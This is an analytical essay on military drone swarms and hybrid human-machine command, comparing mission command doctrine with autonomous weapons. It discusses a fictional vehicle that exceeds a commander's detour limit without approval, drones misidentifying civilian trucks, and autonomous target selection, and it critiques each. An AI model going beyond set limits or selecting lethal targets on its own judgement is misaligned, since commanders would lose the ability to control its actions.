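| Atlas | Up to 96 (state media) | The system (state media) | The drones' software (state media) | Not published | 1 (state media) |
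| Pentagon orchestrator | Not published | Not published | The software, following a commander's order (military) | Not published | 1, as a goal (military) |

Makers and armed forces publish least about what their systems do when links are lost. They may have good reason for secrecy, since an enemy who knows that a drone flies home when jammed can drive it off by jamming it. But outsiders therefore can't judge how most of these systems behave when a hybrid design has to depend on its units alone. DARPA's CODE trials remain more informative about this.

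### Why combat groups are smaller than demonstration groups

The combat groups with published sizes have between three and eight drones. Groups in trials are often larger, although the British Army has experimented with a swarm of eight aircraft, according to Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory. In *Auterion conducts live fire swarm drone strike test* (Biggs, 2026), Meier says his company has shown swarms of 22 with the US Marine Corps. Swarmer, whose usual group has three drones, has tested 25 together and designed its software for up to 690. In the OFFSET exercise, one user controlled 174 vehicles.

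Radio traffic is one reason for the difference. Cherevko reports that Swarmer's drones at one stage overloaded their network by exchanging too much information. If each drone broadcasts once and every other drone hears it, three drones receive six messages in total and 25 drones receive 600. Some Ukrainian analysts told The Economist that mature swarms of tens of drones were still two or three years away, largely because mesh networks are hard to scale up. The Budapest researchers avoided this problem with 100 drones by having them send only short position reports, and they faced no enemy jamming.

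Cherevko notes that drones with swarming software are more expensive, which may limit how many an army buys. A small group may also be enough. Two bombers with 25 small bombs each can attack a stretch of trench, and sending 20 more would risk more drones for little benefit.

The evidence for larger swarms in combat is much weaker. Russian military commentators described Ukrainian attacks with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front in March 2026, and The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a part. The number of drones alone doesn't show that they were swarming, because hundreds of pilots can attack the same area without their drones coordinating. In Gaza in 2021, Israel used what the same survey calls the first combat drone swarm, but it is unclear how those drones communicated.

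US forces have used LUCAS, a $35,000 attack drone, against Iran. SOFX's *Pentagon Taps Shield AI to Power LUCAS Drone Swarms with Hivemind Software* reports that the Pentagon has since chosen swarming software for the drone. The earlier combat missions therefore aren't evidence that the software works in war.

Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, according to *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026), an article for the think tank CEPA. This is the most impressive figure for combat use, but it comes from people who sell the technology. Fink and Westlake openly state that "we develop these systems", and they want NATO to include coordinated autonomy in its doctrine, procurement and training. The figure is good evidence that soldiers find the software useful, but it can't show how often they use it to fly a swarm, because the article doesn't say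 how many of the missions involved more than one drone.

### What "one operator" leaves out

Swarmer's system needs three people (a planner, a navigator and an operator) where the conventional arrangement would need nine. With the usual group of three drones, that is still one person per drone. If the same crew could also handle the group of eight, there would be almost three drones per person.

In claims about swarms, "a single operator" usually means only the person giving the orders. Auterion didn't say in its announcement how many people prepared, armed and launched the three drones in Florida. A full Atlas group would include two launch vehicles, a command vehicle and a support vehicle for maintenance, all of which presumably need people to drive and maintain them. Even so, software that replaces pilots could help an army that has plenty of drivers and mechanics but few trained pilots.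 Meier told Biggs that the United States, Britain and Germany can't train pilots on the scale that Ukraine has.

One operator also can't yet direct many such groups together. Auterion is building a system that would let a commander launch drones from many places in one attack, but Meier said in January that "that coordination piece right now does not exist".

### When "swarm" means a list of priorities

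Some systems that makers or journalists call swarms divide their tasks using a ranked list. This idea predates the current drones. The British Brimstone anti-tank missile, in service for more than 20 years, can be fired in salvoes, with the first missile attacking the most important target, the second the next most important, and so on. V2U drones follow a similar order, with a rule for taking over after a miss. Nemyx also uses an order of priority, but its drones exchange messages, so one can replace another that it can't see.

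Assigning targets in a fixed order needs very little communication, but it can send drones farther than necessary. If a red drone is close to the second target and an orange drone is close to the first, a colour order that puts red before orange still sends each drone to the more distant target. An auction would probably swap their targets.

The order can also break down when a V2U drone loses sight of the one ahead of it. That drone may move up in the order, and The Straits Times notes that the drones behind it can move up too. With four drones and four targets, the second drone could join the first in attacking the top target. The third and fourth would each move up one place, and no drone would attack the last target.

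Under Karam and colleagues' test, drones coordinate when one adjusts its plans in response to another. A V2U group passes when one drone takes over after another misses. Otherwise, its drones follow a division of labour that someone fixed before take-off. Swarmer's bombers decide more in the air, using their current battery levels, bombs and positions to settle which attacks next. Pasika's drones communicate while they wait, but the published account doesn't describe them dividing up targets.

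### Which decisions have moved to machines

In the Swarmer and Nemyx systems, the drones now do most of the flying themselves. They plan routes, avoid each other, time their attacks and steer during the final approach, while people still choose the area and authorise the use of force. Shield AI, which makes the new software for LUCAS, says its drones can "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention", while one operator keeps command of the swarm. Both statements could be true if the drones decide only how to carry out the operator's orders, but the company doesn't make clear whether they can also choose whom to attack.

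Target selection is the decision most clearly shifting from people to machines. Meier told Manson that a human commander always checks a target chosen by AI before allowing a strike, but that the technology can already complete the whole process without a person. He considers it a political decision whether to use it that way. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone chose a target and bombed it, using a map that a person had drawn. That was a single drone, so machines can gain control over target selection without any advance in swarming.

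In the June trials of Swarm Forge, drones had to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickup trucks parked outside the area of operations, but the human commanders rejected the targets. The Pentagon official who described the trials to Manson thought the drones' software had reverted to its earlier training in identifying white Toyota Hilux trucks in the desert.

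The drones misidentified the trucks and also failed to rule them out for being outside the area. A separate program that checks every proposal against fixed limits, like the one in Grosvenor and colleagues' system, could have caught the location error without recognising the trucks, but it wouldn't have helped if they had been parked inside the area.

The official described people in these trials as "on the loop" because the drones can find and attack a target autonomously, but also said that a human commander confirms the choice of target. If the drones have to wait for that confirmation, the commander is in the loop for the decision to attack.

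## How mission command works between people

Mission command, in which superiors set the purpose and subordinates choose the method, is the closest human counterpart to hybrid control. Armies developed it because a general could not see most of a large battlefield, and orders sent by messenger could be out of date when they arrived.

### From Prussia to NATO

The doctrine's German name is *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics". The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces it to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806 (the manual gives the date as 1809). The reformers realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did and would respond better if they could act on what they knew.

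Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, did much to turn this idea into a system. He thought no plan was reliable beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so he named the objective and left tactical details to his subordinates. He warned that a commander who kept intervening would take over other people's work until he had more tasks than he could complete. After wars against Denmark, Austria and France, the German army wrote the approach into its drill regulations of 1888. The regulations obliged officers to do what they personally judged the situation required, even if that meant departing from earlier orders.

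The US Army has preferred mission command since the 1980s, according to its earlier manual *ADRP 6-0*. The British Army took about 30 years to adopt it, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. The UK Ministry of Defence (2022), summarising British doctrine, bases mission command on a clear statement of intent and the freedom to act on it, but says subordinates must stay responsive to direction from above. NATO's *AJP-01* includes mission command among the basic tenets of allied operations.

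The US Army's 2019 manual still appears to be current. The Army revised its main operations manual in March 2025 to account for drones, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Army Rewrites Drone Doctrine Force-Wide as “Drone Dominance” Becomes Priority*. The US Air Force issued a new command and control manual in January 2025. Its separate mission command manual dates from 2023 and is not among the May 2026 revisions listed in the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026).

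### One order, written twice

Suppose that a lieutenant and twelve soldiers, instead of twelve drones, have to watch the three bridges over the river. A commander could give the lieutenant detailed instructions:

> Leave camp at 21:00 and follow the forest track to the river. Post four soldiers at each bridge by 23:00. Count the vehicles that cross and report by radio every hour. Leave at 05:00 by the same track.

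Or the commander could write the same order as intent:

> The brigade will attack across the river at noon. By dawn it needs to know where enemy vehicles are crossing, so it can attack where the enemy is weakest. The enemy must not discover our interest in the river. Stay on this bank and fire only in self-defence. If you can't watch all three bridges, watch the southern one, which suits our tanks best. Choose your own route, positions and timings.

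At midnight the radio fails, and the lieutenant sees enemy engineers building a fourth bridge. A lieutenant who follows the detailed instructions exactly will keep counting vehicles at the other three. But a lieutenant who understands the intent knows that the new bridge matters, and can move two soldiers to watch it and send a runner back with the news. The lieutenant also knows not to attack the engineers, because that would reveal the brigade's interest.

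Detailed instructions would be safer if the brigade's artillery were going to shell part of the riverbank at 04:00, since soldiers who had chosen their own positions might be there.

A commander can check that a subordinate has understood the intent by asking for a plan. In April 1864, during the American Civil War, Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources. He left Sherman "free to execute it in your own way", but asked to see his plan as early as possible. Sherman replied six days later, promising to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant, although Grant's instructions, as the Army's manual quotes them, had not explicitly asked for this.

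### Seven principles for a patrol without a radio

The U.S. Army bases mission command on seven principles. Each helps the lieutenant in a different way after the radio fails.

| Principle | Meaning | Use to the cut-off patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Skill gained from training, education and experience | The lieutenant can find another route and recognise what the engineers are building |
| Mutual trust | Confidence in each other's ability and support | The lieutenant acts without fear of blame, and the commander doesn't assume the worst from the silence |
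| Shared understanding | A common view of the situation and the purpose | The lieutenant can work out what the commander would want |
| Commander's intent | A short statement of the purpose and desired end state | It replaces new orders and limits what the lieutenant may do |
| Mission orders | Orders that state the result and leave the method open | The lieutenant can move soldiers without permission |
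| Disciplined initiative | A duty to act within the intent when orders no longer fit | The lieutenant has to respond to the new bridge |
| Risk acceptance | Taking reasonable risks instead of waiting for certainty | The lieutenant can leave one bridge thinly watched |

The intent has to be short enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. William Slim, a British field marshal in the Second World War, let his staff write his orders but always drafted the intention himself.

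Disciplined initiative allows subordinates to depart from an order, but they first have to consider whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation, and whether the action serves the commander's intent. If there is time, they should try to report before acting. If they can't decide whether to ask or act, the Army wants them to act within that intent. The commander remains responsible for the result.

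The manual's example of lost contact is the invasion of Sicily in July 1943, when winds of up to 40 knots blew American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups cut communication lines, set up roadblocks and attacked nearby positions instead of spending hours trying to regroup. Some German reports overstated their numbers tenfold. The Army chose this example because it ended well, so it can't show how often scattered troops are this effective.

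Shared understanding is the principle most at risk when communication is lost for a long time. The Army calls it perishable and tells commanders and subordinates to keep communicating to maintain it. If the brigade postpones its attack while the radio is down, the lieutenant won't know and will take risks to meet the old deadline.

### How the Air Force changed its formula

Early American air commanders wanted more central control, unlike the Prussian reformers, who wanted to give subordinates more freedom. Baltrusaitis (2004), in *Centralized Control with Decentralized Execution*, explains that in the First World War ground commanders controlled the aircraft attached to their own units, so nobody could easily concentrate them. At St Mihiel in September 1918, General Billy Mitchell massed aircraft under his own control, with major success. By 1943 an Army manual required centralised control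 of air power. Decentralised execution came later, so that crews could respond to local conditions. The formula "centralized control, decentralized execution" guided the US Air Force for more than 45 years, according to the Mitchell Institute (2023).

Headquarters sometimes dictated how crews carried out their missions. In the Linebacker II raids on North Vietnam in 1972, planners in Nebraska repeatedly sent B-52 bombers towards Hanoi from the same direction and at the same altitude. They banned evasive manoeuvres on bombing runs and specified how steeply pilots should turn afterwards. The enemy shot down or damaged 24 bombers. The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023) blames planners who had prepared for nuclear war, where strict obedience is essential, and who ignored what returning crews told them.

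In 2021 the Air Force changed the formula to "centralized command, distributed control, decentralized execution". Mulgund gives two main reasons in *Evolving the Command and Control of Airpower*: the old wording blurred the difference between command and control, and an enemy able to attack headquarters and communications could cut units off from the centre.

Under centralised command, one air commander is responsible for the whole air effort and sets its priorities. Distributed control gives subordinate commanders the authority to plan, prepare, carry out and assess their own operations. Decentralised execution lets the people on a mission adapt their tasks to achieve its purpose. For example, a pilot leading a raid may change how the aircraft attack, but a wing commander with distributed control can also decide which raids to launch.

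A wing based in Turkey worked much like this in the 1991 Gulf War, 30 years before the new formula. The air headquarters gave it three broad tasks: attack air bases in northern Iraq, tie down Iraqi ground forces near the Turkish border, and attack nuclear, biological and chemical facilities. The wing planned its own raids and flew 50 to 60 combat sorties a day. Headquarters could still order particular missions, but did so only occasionally.

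The new formula is still partly an aspiration. The U.S. Air Force's *Command and Control* (2025) states that control through the central air operations centre is still preferred and that commanders use distributed control only under certain conditions. The manual also criticises recent operations for treating delegation as a contract, in which a subordinate may do one thing if another happens. The Air Force wants commanders to state what subordinates must and must not do, and to leave everything else to their judgement, including how to respond to events nobody predicted.

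### When initiative damages the plan

Robert E. Lee's defeat at Gettysburg in July 1863 is a debated example of delegation going wrong. Lee, the Confederate commander, usually gave his generals wide discretion. His cavalry commander, J. E. B. Stuart, used that discretion to ride around the Union army and was out of touch for about a week, leaving Lee short of information about the enemy. On 1 July Henry Heth's division began a battle Lee had wanted to avoid until his army had gathered. Later that day Lee told Richard Ewell to take a hill if he found it practicable, but to avoid a general engagement until more troops arrived. Ewell did not attack, and Union forces strengthened their position overnight.

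Some historians blame Stuart for too much initiative and Ewell for too little. Others blame Lee because his orders didn't make clear which aim mattered more. Some doubt that Ewell could have taken the hill at all. If Lee's orders were the problem, Gettysburg is better evidence against vague intent than against delegation.

Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, make the more general objection that military brilliance is rare and that subordinates with the same information and intent will still reach different decisions. Acting quickly does not help if the decision is bad. Their example is George Custer, who used his freedom of action to attack at the Little Bighorn in 1876 and died with more than 200 of his men.

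If each of five officers has a 90 per cent chance of responding to a surprise as their commander would wish, and their judgements are independent, the chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Differing responses are a serious problem if five units have to cross a river together, but they can be an advantage if the units are trying to solve a new problem, because one good idea may help them all. Hill and Niemi recount that in Normandy in 1944 one soldier thought of fitting tanks with metal prongs to break through hedgerows, and the modification soon became standard.

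### Why armies profess delegation and still micromanage

General Stephen Townsend, then head of the US Army's training command, admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere". The Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* reports that senior leaders thought mandatory training had deprived junior leaders of chances to lead. Army War College students also blamed bureaucracy on peacetime bases, according to War Room, the college's online journal. This undermines the doctrine in war, because trust and judgement take practice, and officers who need approval for every training exercise have had little chance to develop them.

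Commanders also have personal reasons to keep control. The U.S. Air Force warns that commanders held responsible for failures they could not reasonably have prevented will protect themselves by withholding authority from subordinates. It concedes that its operations became centralised at all levels over several decades while its doctrine praised decentralisation.

Better communications make it easier for commanders to intervene. Baltrusaitis describes an attack on an Iraqi radar site during US-led patrols of southern Iraq after the Gulf War. The commander obtained pictures from two reconnaissance aircraft, told the strike aircraft which direction to attack from, and had the pilot describe the target over the radio before allowing the drop. He did this many times, frustrating pilots who saw it as an insult to their competence. However, the operation was politically sensitive, and the bomb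 destroyed the site with little damage to the surrounding neighbourhood.

Central approval did far more harm near Bihać in Bosnia in March 1994, when Serb artillery fired on French peacekeepers. Two NATO aircraft arrived within minutes of the request for help, but the UN official who had to approve an attack took several hours while seeking a political solution. Many French soldiers were injured while they waited. Bad weather, poor communications and difficulty finding the targets again then ended the mission. The delay at the Iraqi radar site did little harm because nobody was under fire while the commander checked the target.

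In *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*, Galey (2026), a US Air Force major, argues that commanders too easily assume they have to direct a fight because they can observe it. He wants armed forces to share information as widely as possible while leaving decisions with subordinates. His model is the Battle of Britain, in which the Royal Air Force combined reports from radar stations and observers into a shared picture, and local sector stations directed the fighters. The system was more centralised than Galey suggests, because group headquarters above the sectors generally chose which squadrons to send up.

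A weakness of Galey's proposal is that enemy jamming of communications makes delegation necessary but also cuts off the information subordinates need to decide well. His partial answer is for commanders and subordinates to build a common understanding during planning, before they lose contact. That works best in a short outage, when the situation is likely to have changed less.

### Varying the degree of delegation

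Hill and Niemi argue that better communications weaken the case for always delegating. If headquarters can see as much as the officer at the front, the person with the best judgement may be far from the battle. They cite Apollo 13, where engineers on the ground had to work out how the astronauts could make an air filter from what was on board. They therefore want each decision to go to whoever understands the situation best and can decide in time.

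They call this "flexive command" and propose four questions for choosing the level of control: how quickly decisions must be made, how complex the problems are, how difficult it is to communicate, and what failure would mean politically and strategically. Fast decisions and poor communications favour delegation, while hard technical problems and grave political consequences favour central control.

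The questions lead to a clear answer for the Iraqi radar site, where the commander had time, good communications and political reasons for caution. They are less helpful for Bihać, where the danger to the soldiers was a reason to act quickly and the political risk was a reason to seek central approval. Hill and Niemi acknowledge that their framework offers questions more than prescriptions.

Much of Hill and Niemi's case is already in official doctrine. They quote a 1996 manual in which the US Marine Corps expects every commander to mix detailed orders with mission orders. The US Air Force excludes nuclear operations from mission command because they require uniformity. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Maritime Power* pairs mission command with "directive command". The US Army's 2019 manual, published after Hill and Niemi's article, calls for decentralised execution "appropriate to the situation",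 although it still tells commanders to allow as much freedom as the risk permits.

The right level of control can also change within one operation. When helicopters carry troops into an attack, the Army wants precise timing for the flight and the landing, because a late aircraft endangers the others. Once the troops are on the ground, their orders can be much less detailed.

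## Whether mission command carries over to machines

A drone that loses its link is in much the same position as the lieutenant at the river after the radio failed. Neither can ask for new orders, so both must rely on what the commander told them beforehand. The lieutenant could respond sensibly to the fourth bridge because the order explained why the brigade wanted to know about crossings. Hybrid control already copies mission command's division of labour, but it is much less clear that a machine can notice, as the lieutenant did, that an order no longer fits and work out what the commander would want.

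### Two ratings of the seven principles

In *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020), the American security researcher Robert Bunker called mission command "solely meant for human-to-human C2" (command and control). He judged that machines could fully apply only two of its seven principles. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues reassessed six of the seven in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) and were much more optimistic.

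| Principle | Can a machine apply it? Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues | Nearest equivalent in hybrid control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Not reassessed | Test results for a given task and conditions |
| Mutual trust | No | No | The commander's confidence in the machine |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" | A common map, task list and model of the mission |
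| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | Aims and limits that software can process |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | A task without a fixed route or method |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds | Choosing actions inside the limits |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | A risk threshold set by the commander |

Viher (2020) reviews Bunker's paper and explains the reasoning behind Bunker's ratings. Software can calculate risks and perform a task well, so competence and risk acceptance carry over, but trust doesn't because it is an emotion that grows out of shared experience. A machine can share a logical understanding of a mission but not a moral one. It can follow intent, carry out mission orders and show initiative only when the problem is mathematically well defined. Computers had beaten people at chess, Go and poker, which have fixed rules, but Bunker expected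 people to remain better at handling the complexity of a battlefield.

Hepworth and colleagues focus more on what a machine does than on what it feels or understands. In their view, it needs only a working model of the mission, including its aims and constraints. The commander's intent supplies the objectives and limits that planning software needs, and mission orders suit such software because they leave the method open. The machine shows initiative when it combines simple actions into a sequence that nobody programmed for that event.

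The two sides therefore disagree partly about what the principles mean. Hepworth and colleagues' standard is more useful to a commander, since a drone that reliably serves an order's purpose is useful whether or not it understands that purpose as a soldier would. But neither paper tested whether machines meet that standard. Bunker's games are also a weaker argument than they were in 2020, because language models can now work from loosely worded instructions. Hepworth and colleagues, meanwhile, rate shared understanding "Yes" even though they concede that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined".

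According to both papers, a machine can't trust its commander. Trust helped the lieutenant act without fear of blame, but a drone has no such fear, so its lack of trust matters less than the commander's confidence in it. Experience can build that confidence. *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020), which argues that all seven principles suit such weapons, cites a survey of troops who direct air strikes. The troops considered drones riskier than crewed aircraft, but those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them.

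Soldiers can also be confident in a machine because they misunderstand it. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers might think it had become attached to the sergeant, when in fact its software gave too much weight to familiar data. They might then expect it to stay with the sergeant when it wouldn't.

Mission command gives officers practice in making decisions and spares them the frustration of constant interference. Neither benefit applies to drones, whose judgement doesn't deteriorate if the centre directs every move for a month. The case for delegating to machines therefore rests on speed, local information and unreliable links. When the centre can decide fast enough and has the information and reliable links it needs, it can take decisions back with less harm than if it were commanding people.

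### The wounded soldier and the fallen tree

Hepworth and colleagues base much of their reassessment on a fictional rescue. A soldier needs urgent surgery, but enemy air defences keep helicopters away. The commander tells an uncrewed ground vehicle, in ordinary speech, to take the soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle proposes three routes. The commander chooses the partly covered one, puts concealment ahead of speed, and asks the vehicle to send a message and a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time.

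On the way, the vehicle slows down because it is raising too much dust. This adds 2 or 3 per cent, so it carries on and reports the change. It then finds a fallen tree across the track. A detour would add 7 per cent, and the vehicle's message does not reach the commander at first. The vehicle takes the detour immediately, and the commander receives the message partway through and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, because the vehicle went beyond its limit to serve the larger purpose. But it's unclear whether the order set such a limit, since the commander asked to be told about a long detour but didn't say whether the vehicle had to wait for a reply. The vehicle also seems to follow a built-in rule that gives it more freedom when communication fails. If so, its designers had foreseen that it might lose contact, even though they hadn't foreseen the tree.

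In the story, the limit also has no hidden reason. Suppose the commander had wanted to hear about detours because another unit had laid mines beside the track. The vehicle would have driven the casualty into the minefield. A human driver who didn't know about the mines might have done the same. Because a limit can have a reason the machine doesn't know, the machine shouldn't treat every limit as flexible, and the commander needs to mark which are absolute and which are preferences. A rule that grants more freedom whenever the link fails would be especially dangerous for a weapon, since an enemy could trigger it with a jammer.

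The story is weak evidence because its writers decided that the vehicle would succeed. It shows what Hepworth and colleagues mean by machine initiative, but it can't justify changing a rating from "Yes and no" to "Yes".

### Corbett's plan for a jammed drone

In a 2025 essay for the Modern War Institute, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point proposed loading drones with the key tasks from a commander's intent. These are the main things a force must do to reach the desired end state, and they are the part of the intent that is easiest to turn into software.

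In his example, a ground unit has to find enemy equipment so that artillery can destroy it. Before launch, soldiers load each drone with the areas to search and a list of targets in order of importance. When jamming cuts the drones off from their operators, each drone reverts to its key tasks and visits the areas in order, while recognition software compares its camera images with the target list. If satellite navigation fails as well, the drone estimates its position from its own movements and by mapping its surroundings.

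When it finds a match, the drone calculates the target's coordinates. It can't transmit them, so it flies back to where it lost the link, then on towards the operator until it reconnects. It reports the target and receives new tasks. In Corbett's example the drone never has to use force, though he acknowledges that its report will probably lead another unit to attack.

Corbett thinks the necessary technology exists but that no military system combines all of it. If cut off, his drone would continue the harmless parts of its task and then seek contact, which are two of the options open to any cut-off unit. This makes the proposal more cautious than the word "intent" suggests.

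The drone's instructions are closer to a conditional plan than to mission command. If the link fails, the drone searches its assigned areas, and if it sees something on its list, it works out the coordinates and heads back. It has no information about why these tasks matter. If it flew over engineers building a fourth bridge, it would report them only if the list included bridging equipment.

A conditional plan may still be the better choice for many missions, because engineers can test it and the commander can predict what the drone will do. Corbett favours specific, closed tasks partly because they keep people involved in decisions about force. But a commander who has been told that the drone follows "intent" may expect judgement that it doesn't have.

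### Acting well in a case nobody foresaw

A designer can get closer to intent by giving the drone a score to maximise instead of a fixed sequence of steps. Suppose the drone finds a rocket launcher in the first of three areas and has enough battery for only one trip. Searching each further area takes 15 minutes, and flying back into radio range from any area takes 10 minutes. The chance that a launcher is still where the drone saw it halves every 20 minutes.

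If the drone returns at once, there is a 71 per cent chance that the launcher will still be there when the report arrives. If it searches the other two areas first, that falls to 25 per cent, but the drone may find more launchers. Assume that each area has a 30 per cent chance of containing one. By the time the drone reports, a launcher from the second area has a 42 per cent chance of still being in place, and one from the third has a 71 per cent chance. The expected number of launchers in place is therefore:

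Return at once: 0.71

Search on: 0.25 + (0.3 × 0.42) + (0.3 × 0.71) = 0.59

If the commander wants targets for the artillery, the drone should go back. But if a convoy has to cross one of the three areas at noon and the commander wants to choose the safest, the drone should keep searching. The tasks are the same in both cases, but the purpose is different. With the right score, the drone can make either choice without a rule written for that situation.

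However, the drone can take account only of what its score includes, and a drone that earns points for launchers gets none for the new bridge. To recognise the bridge's importance, it would need enough general knowledge to connect a bridge with a crossing, and a crossing with the brigade's planned attack. A language model may provide that knowledge, but the drone would also need information about what other units were doing and an estimate of how reliable its own interpretation was.

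A simpler solution for reconnaissance is to have the drone photograph any large unexplained change and bring the pictures back early for a person to interpret. Its software only has to detect that the riverbank no longer matches the map, not understand the bridge. This will produce some false alarms, but a wasted trip usually does little harm. An armed drone has no equally useful response to a surprise. It can avoid the worst mistakes by holding fire when the situation doesn't match its instructions, but then it may miss a real threat.

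### Questioning and refusing orders

A human subordinate can tell a commander that an order won't work, and machines can do this to some extent. Hepworth and colleagues' vehicle offers alternative routes with estimates of their risks, and repeats the order back before it leaves. A drone can also reject a task that needs more battery power than it has. These objections concern problems that the machines' designers expected, whereas a lieutenant ordered to watch a river could also ask whether it was worth watching.

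The loss of human refusal is a more serious problem. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, so a commander who wants to attack a village needs the cooperation of people who may say no. Drones provide no such check unless someone builds it in. Designers can add fixed rules, such as a ban on firing near a hospital, that machines will apply regardless of pressure or anger, but anyone who can edit those rules can also remove them.

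Who controls built-in refusals is already in dispute. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March 2026 with what the association calls "unprecedented coercive actions". In June, the White House told agencies in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

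The memorandum allows the government to approve a system that refuses certain orders, but it rules out a manufacturer acting as an independent check during a war, as an individual soldier can. A reasonable military argument for this is that a commander can't plan operations with equipment that its supplier might switch off. As a result, the people who give the orders also control whether the machines can refuse them.

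### Identical errors, exact limits and bulk testing

People given the same intent respond differently, whereas drones running the same software tend to make the same choice. An example is to compare the five officers, who each have a 90 per cent chance of responding as their commander would wish, with five drones whose shared software is right in 90 per cent of situations. This comparison assumes that the officers' mistakes are independent and that the drones always agree.

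| Result | Five officers | Five identical drones |
|---|---|---|
| All respond well | 59% | 90% |
| Some respond well | 41% | 0% |
| All respond badly | 0.001% | 10% |

Both groups average one mistake in every ten decisions. The drones do much better when a task needs all five to act alike, and much worse when one good response would be enough. Real groups differ less, because officers learn from the same instructors and drones see a scene from different angles. A designer can also use different software on some drones, although the drones may then coordinate less well.

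Machines have a clearer advantage in keeping to precise limits. A drone with a correct position and a properly programmed boundary will turn back every time, whereas a tired patrol may wander across a border in the dark. False satellite signals, however, can cause the drone to mistake its position and cross the boundary.

Engineers can also test software far more thoroughly than an army can test a lieutenant. If a drone's true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of 3,000 successful tests in a row would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Such a run is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is lower, at least in conditions like those in the tests. No officer can fight 3,000 realistic battles before taking command, and what one officer learns doesn't transfer exactly to the next.

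The phrase "in conditions like those in the tests" is the weak point, because an enemy will look for conditions that the engineers left out. The Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* partly accounts for this by requiring a new senior review when changes in a weapon's algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures take it outside what officials approved.

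Armed forces also have to monitor how the system performs after they field it, and this is the part of hybrid control that is riskiest for the owner to leave undecided. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them weapons. Three officials didn't know whether their system would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, out of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

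### Who answers for the result

Under mission command, the superior remains responsible for the outcome, and subordinates are responsible for how they use their freedom. A drone can't be responsible for anything, because punishing it would be meaningless and it has no career or conscience to protect. Hepworth and colleagues reply that there is no real gap in responsibility, because people designed, approved and deployed every machine. That is true, but it doesn't establish which of those people should answer for a particular mistake.

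Tan gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm to attack a formation of enemy tanks that scouts found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and the drones search the area for individual tanks that might belong to the formation. If the drones then attack unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible, because the drones determined which tanks still counted as part of the formation.

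Blame should depend on what each person knew and could have prevented. Suppose a drone destroys a tractor after mistaking it for a rocket launcher. If the commander knew that farmers were working in the area and authorised attacks anyway, the commander is the obvious person to blame. If the testers knew that the software confused tractors with launchers and hid it, they carry much of the blame. If everyone took reasonable care, perhaps no individual deserves punishment. Human soldiers also make honest mistakes, but in those cases a person made the final choice and can explain it.

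Better records can narrow the gap. A drone can store its pictures, its confidence in the identification and the limits in force when it fired. Investigators could then distinguish a bad order from bad software, if the drone returned or transmitted its log. The armed force also needs to name, before the mission, who is responsible for the limits and who is responsible for certifying that the software can follow them.

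### Building command into the software

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, propose a model called SYNTHComm, short for synthesized command, that assigns responsibility at three levels. Designers write the basic logic, commanders set the mission's limits, and supervisors watch the system in real time and can override it. Software that gathers information gets more freedom, while any function that selects or attacks a target needs immediate human approval. Annett and Giordano accept the delay this causes because they think only people can judge whether harm to civilians would be excessive.

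By May 2026, eight months later, they had changed their emphasis considerably. In an opinion piece in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, they called the usual demand for human approval of every lethal strike "as obvious as it is wrong". By the time a person reviews a strike, the software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving that person with a narrow choice. They want designers to build the commander's intent into the system from the beginning.

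This is a strong criticism of last-moment approval. Even in the fictional rescue, the commander chose among three routes the vehicle had proposed. If its software had wrongly discarded a better fourth route, the commander would never have seen it. Human staff officers also narrow a commander's options, but the commander can ask them what they left out.

Their technical proposal is less convincing. They divide a machine's behaviour into parts that change slowly, such as following the overall mission, and parts that change quickly, such as reacting to local events. In the standard notation for a filter, it works like this:

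S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

A(f) is how active the machine would be at frequency f without guidance, W(f) is a weight that expresses the commander's priorities, and S(f) is what the machine actually does. For a drone at the river, watching the assigned bridge is slow behaviour, while turning to follow each passing truck is fast. If W is 1 for slow behaviour and 0.2 for fast behaviour, the drone mostly stays at its bridge.

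Speed is a poor guide to importance. A commander wants drones to keep fast reactions such as dodging a pylon, whereas a drone might fire only once during a mission. Annett and Giordano would adjust the weights to suit the context and risk, but they don't explain how to choose the numbers and report no trials. Simple prohibitions, such as "never fire outside this area", are easier to understand and check than weights.

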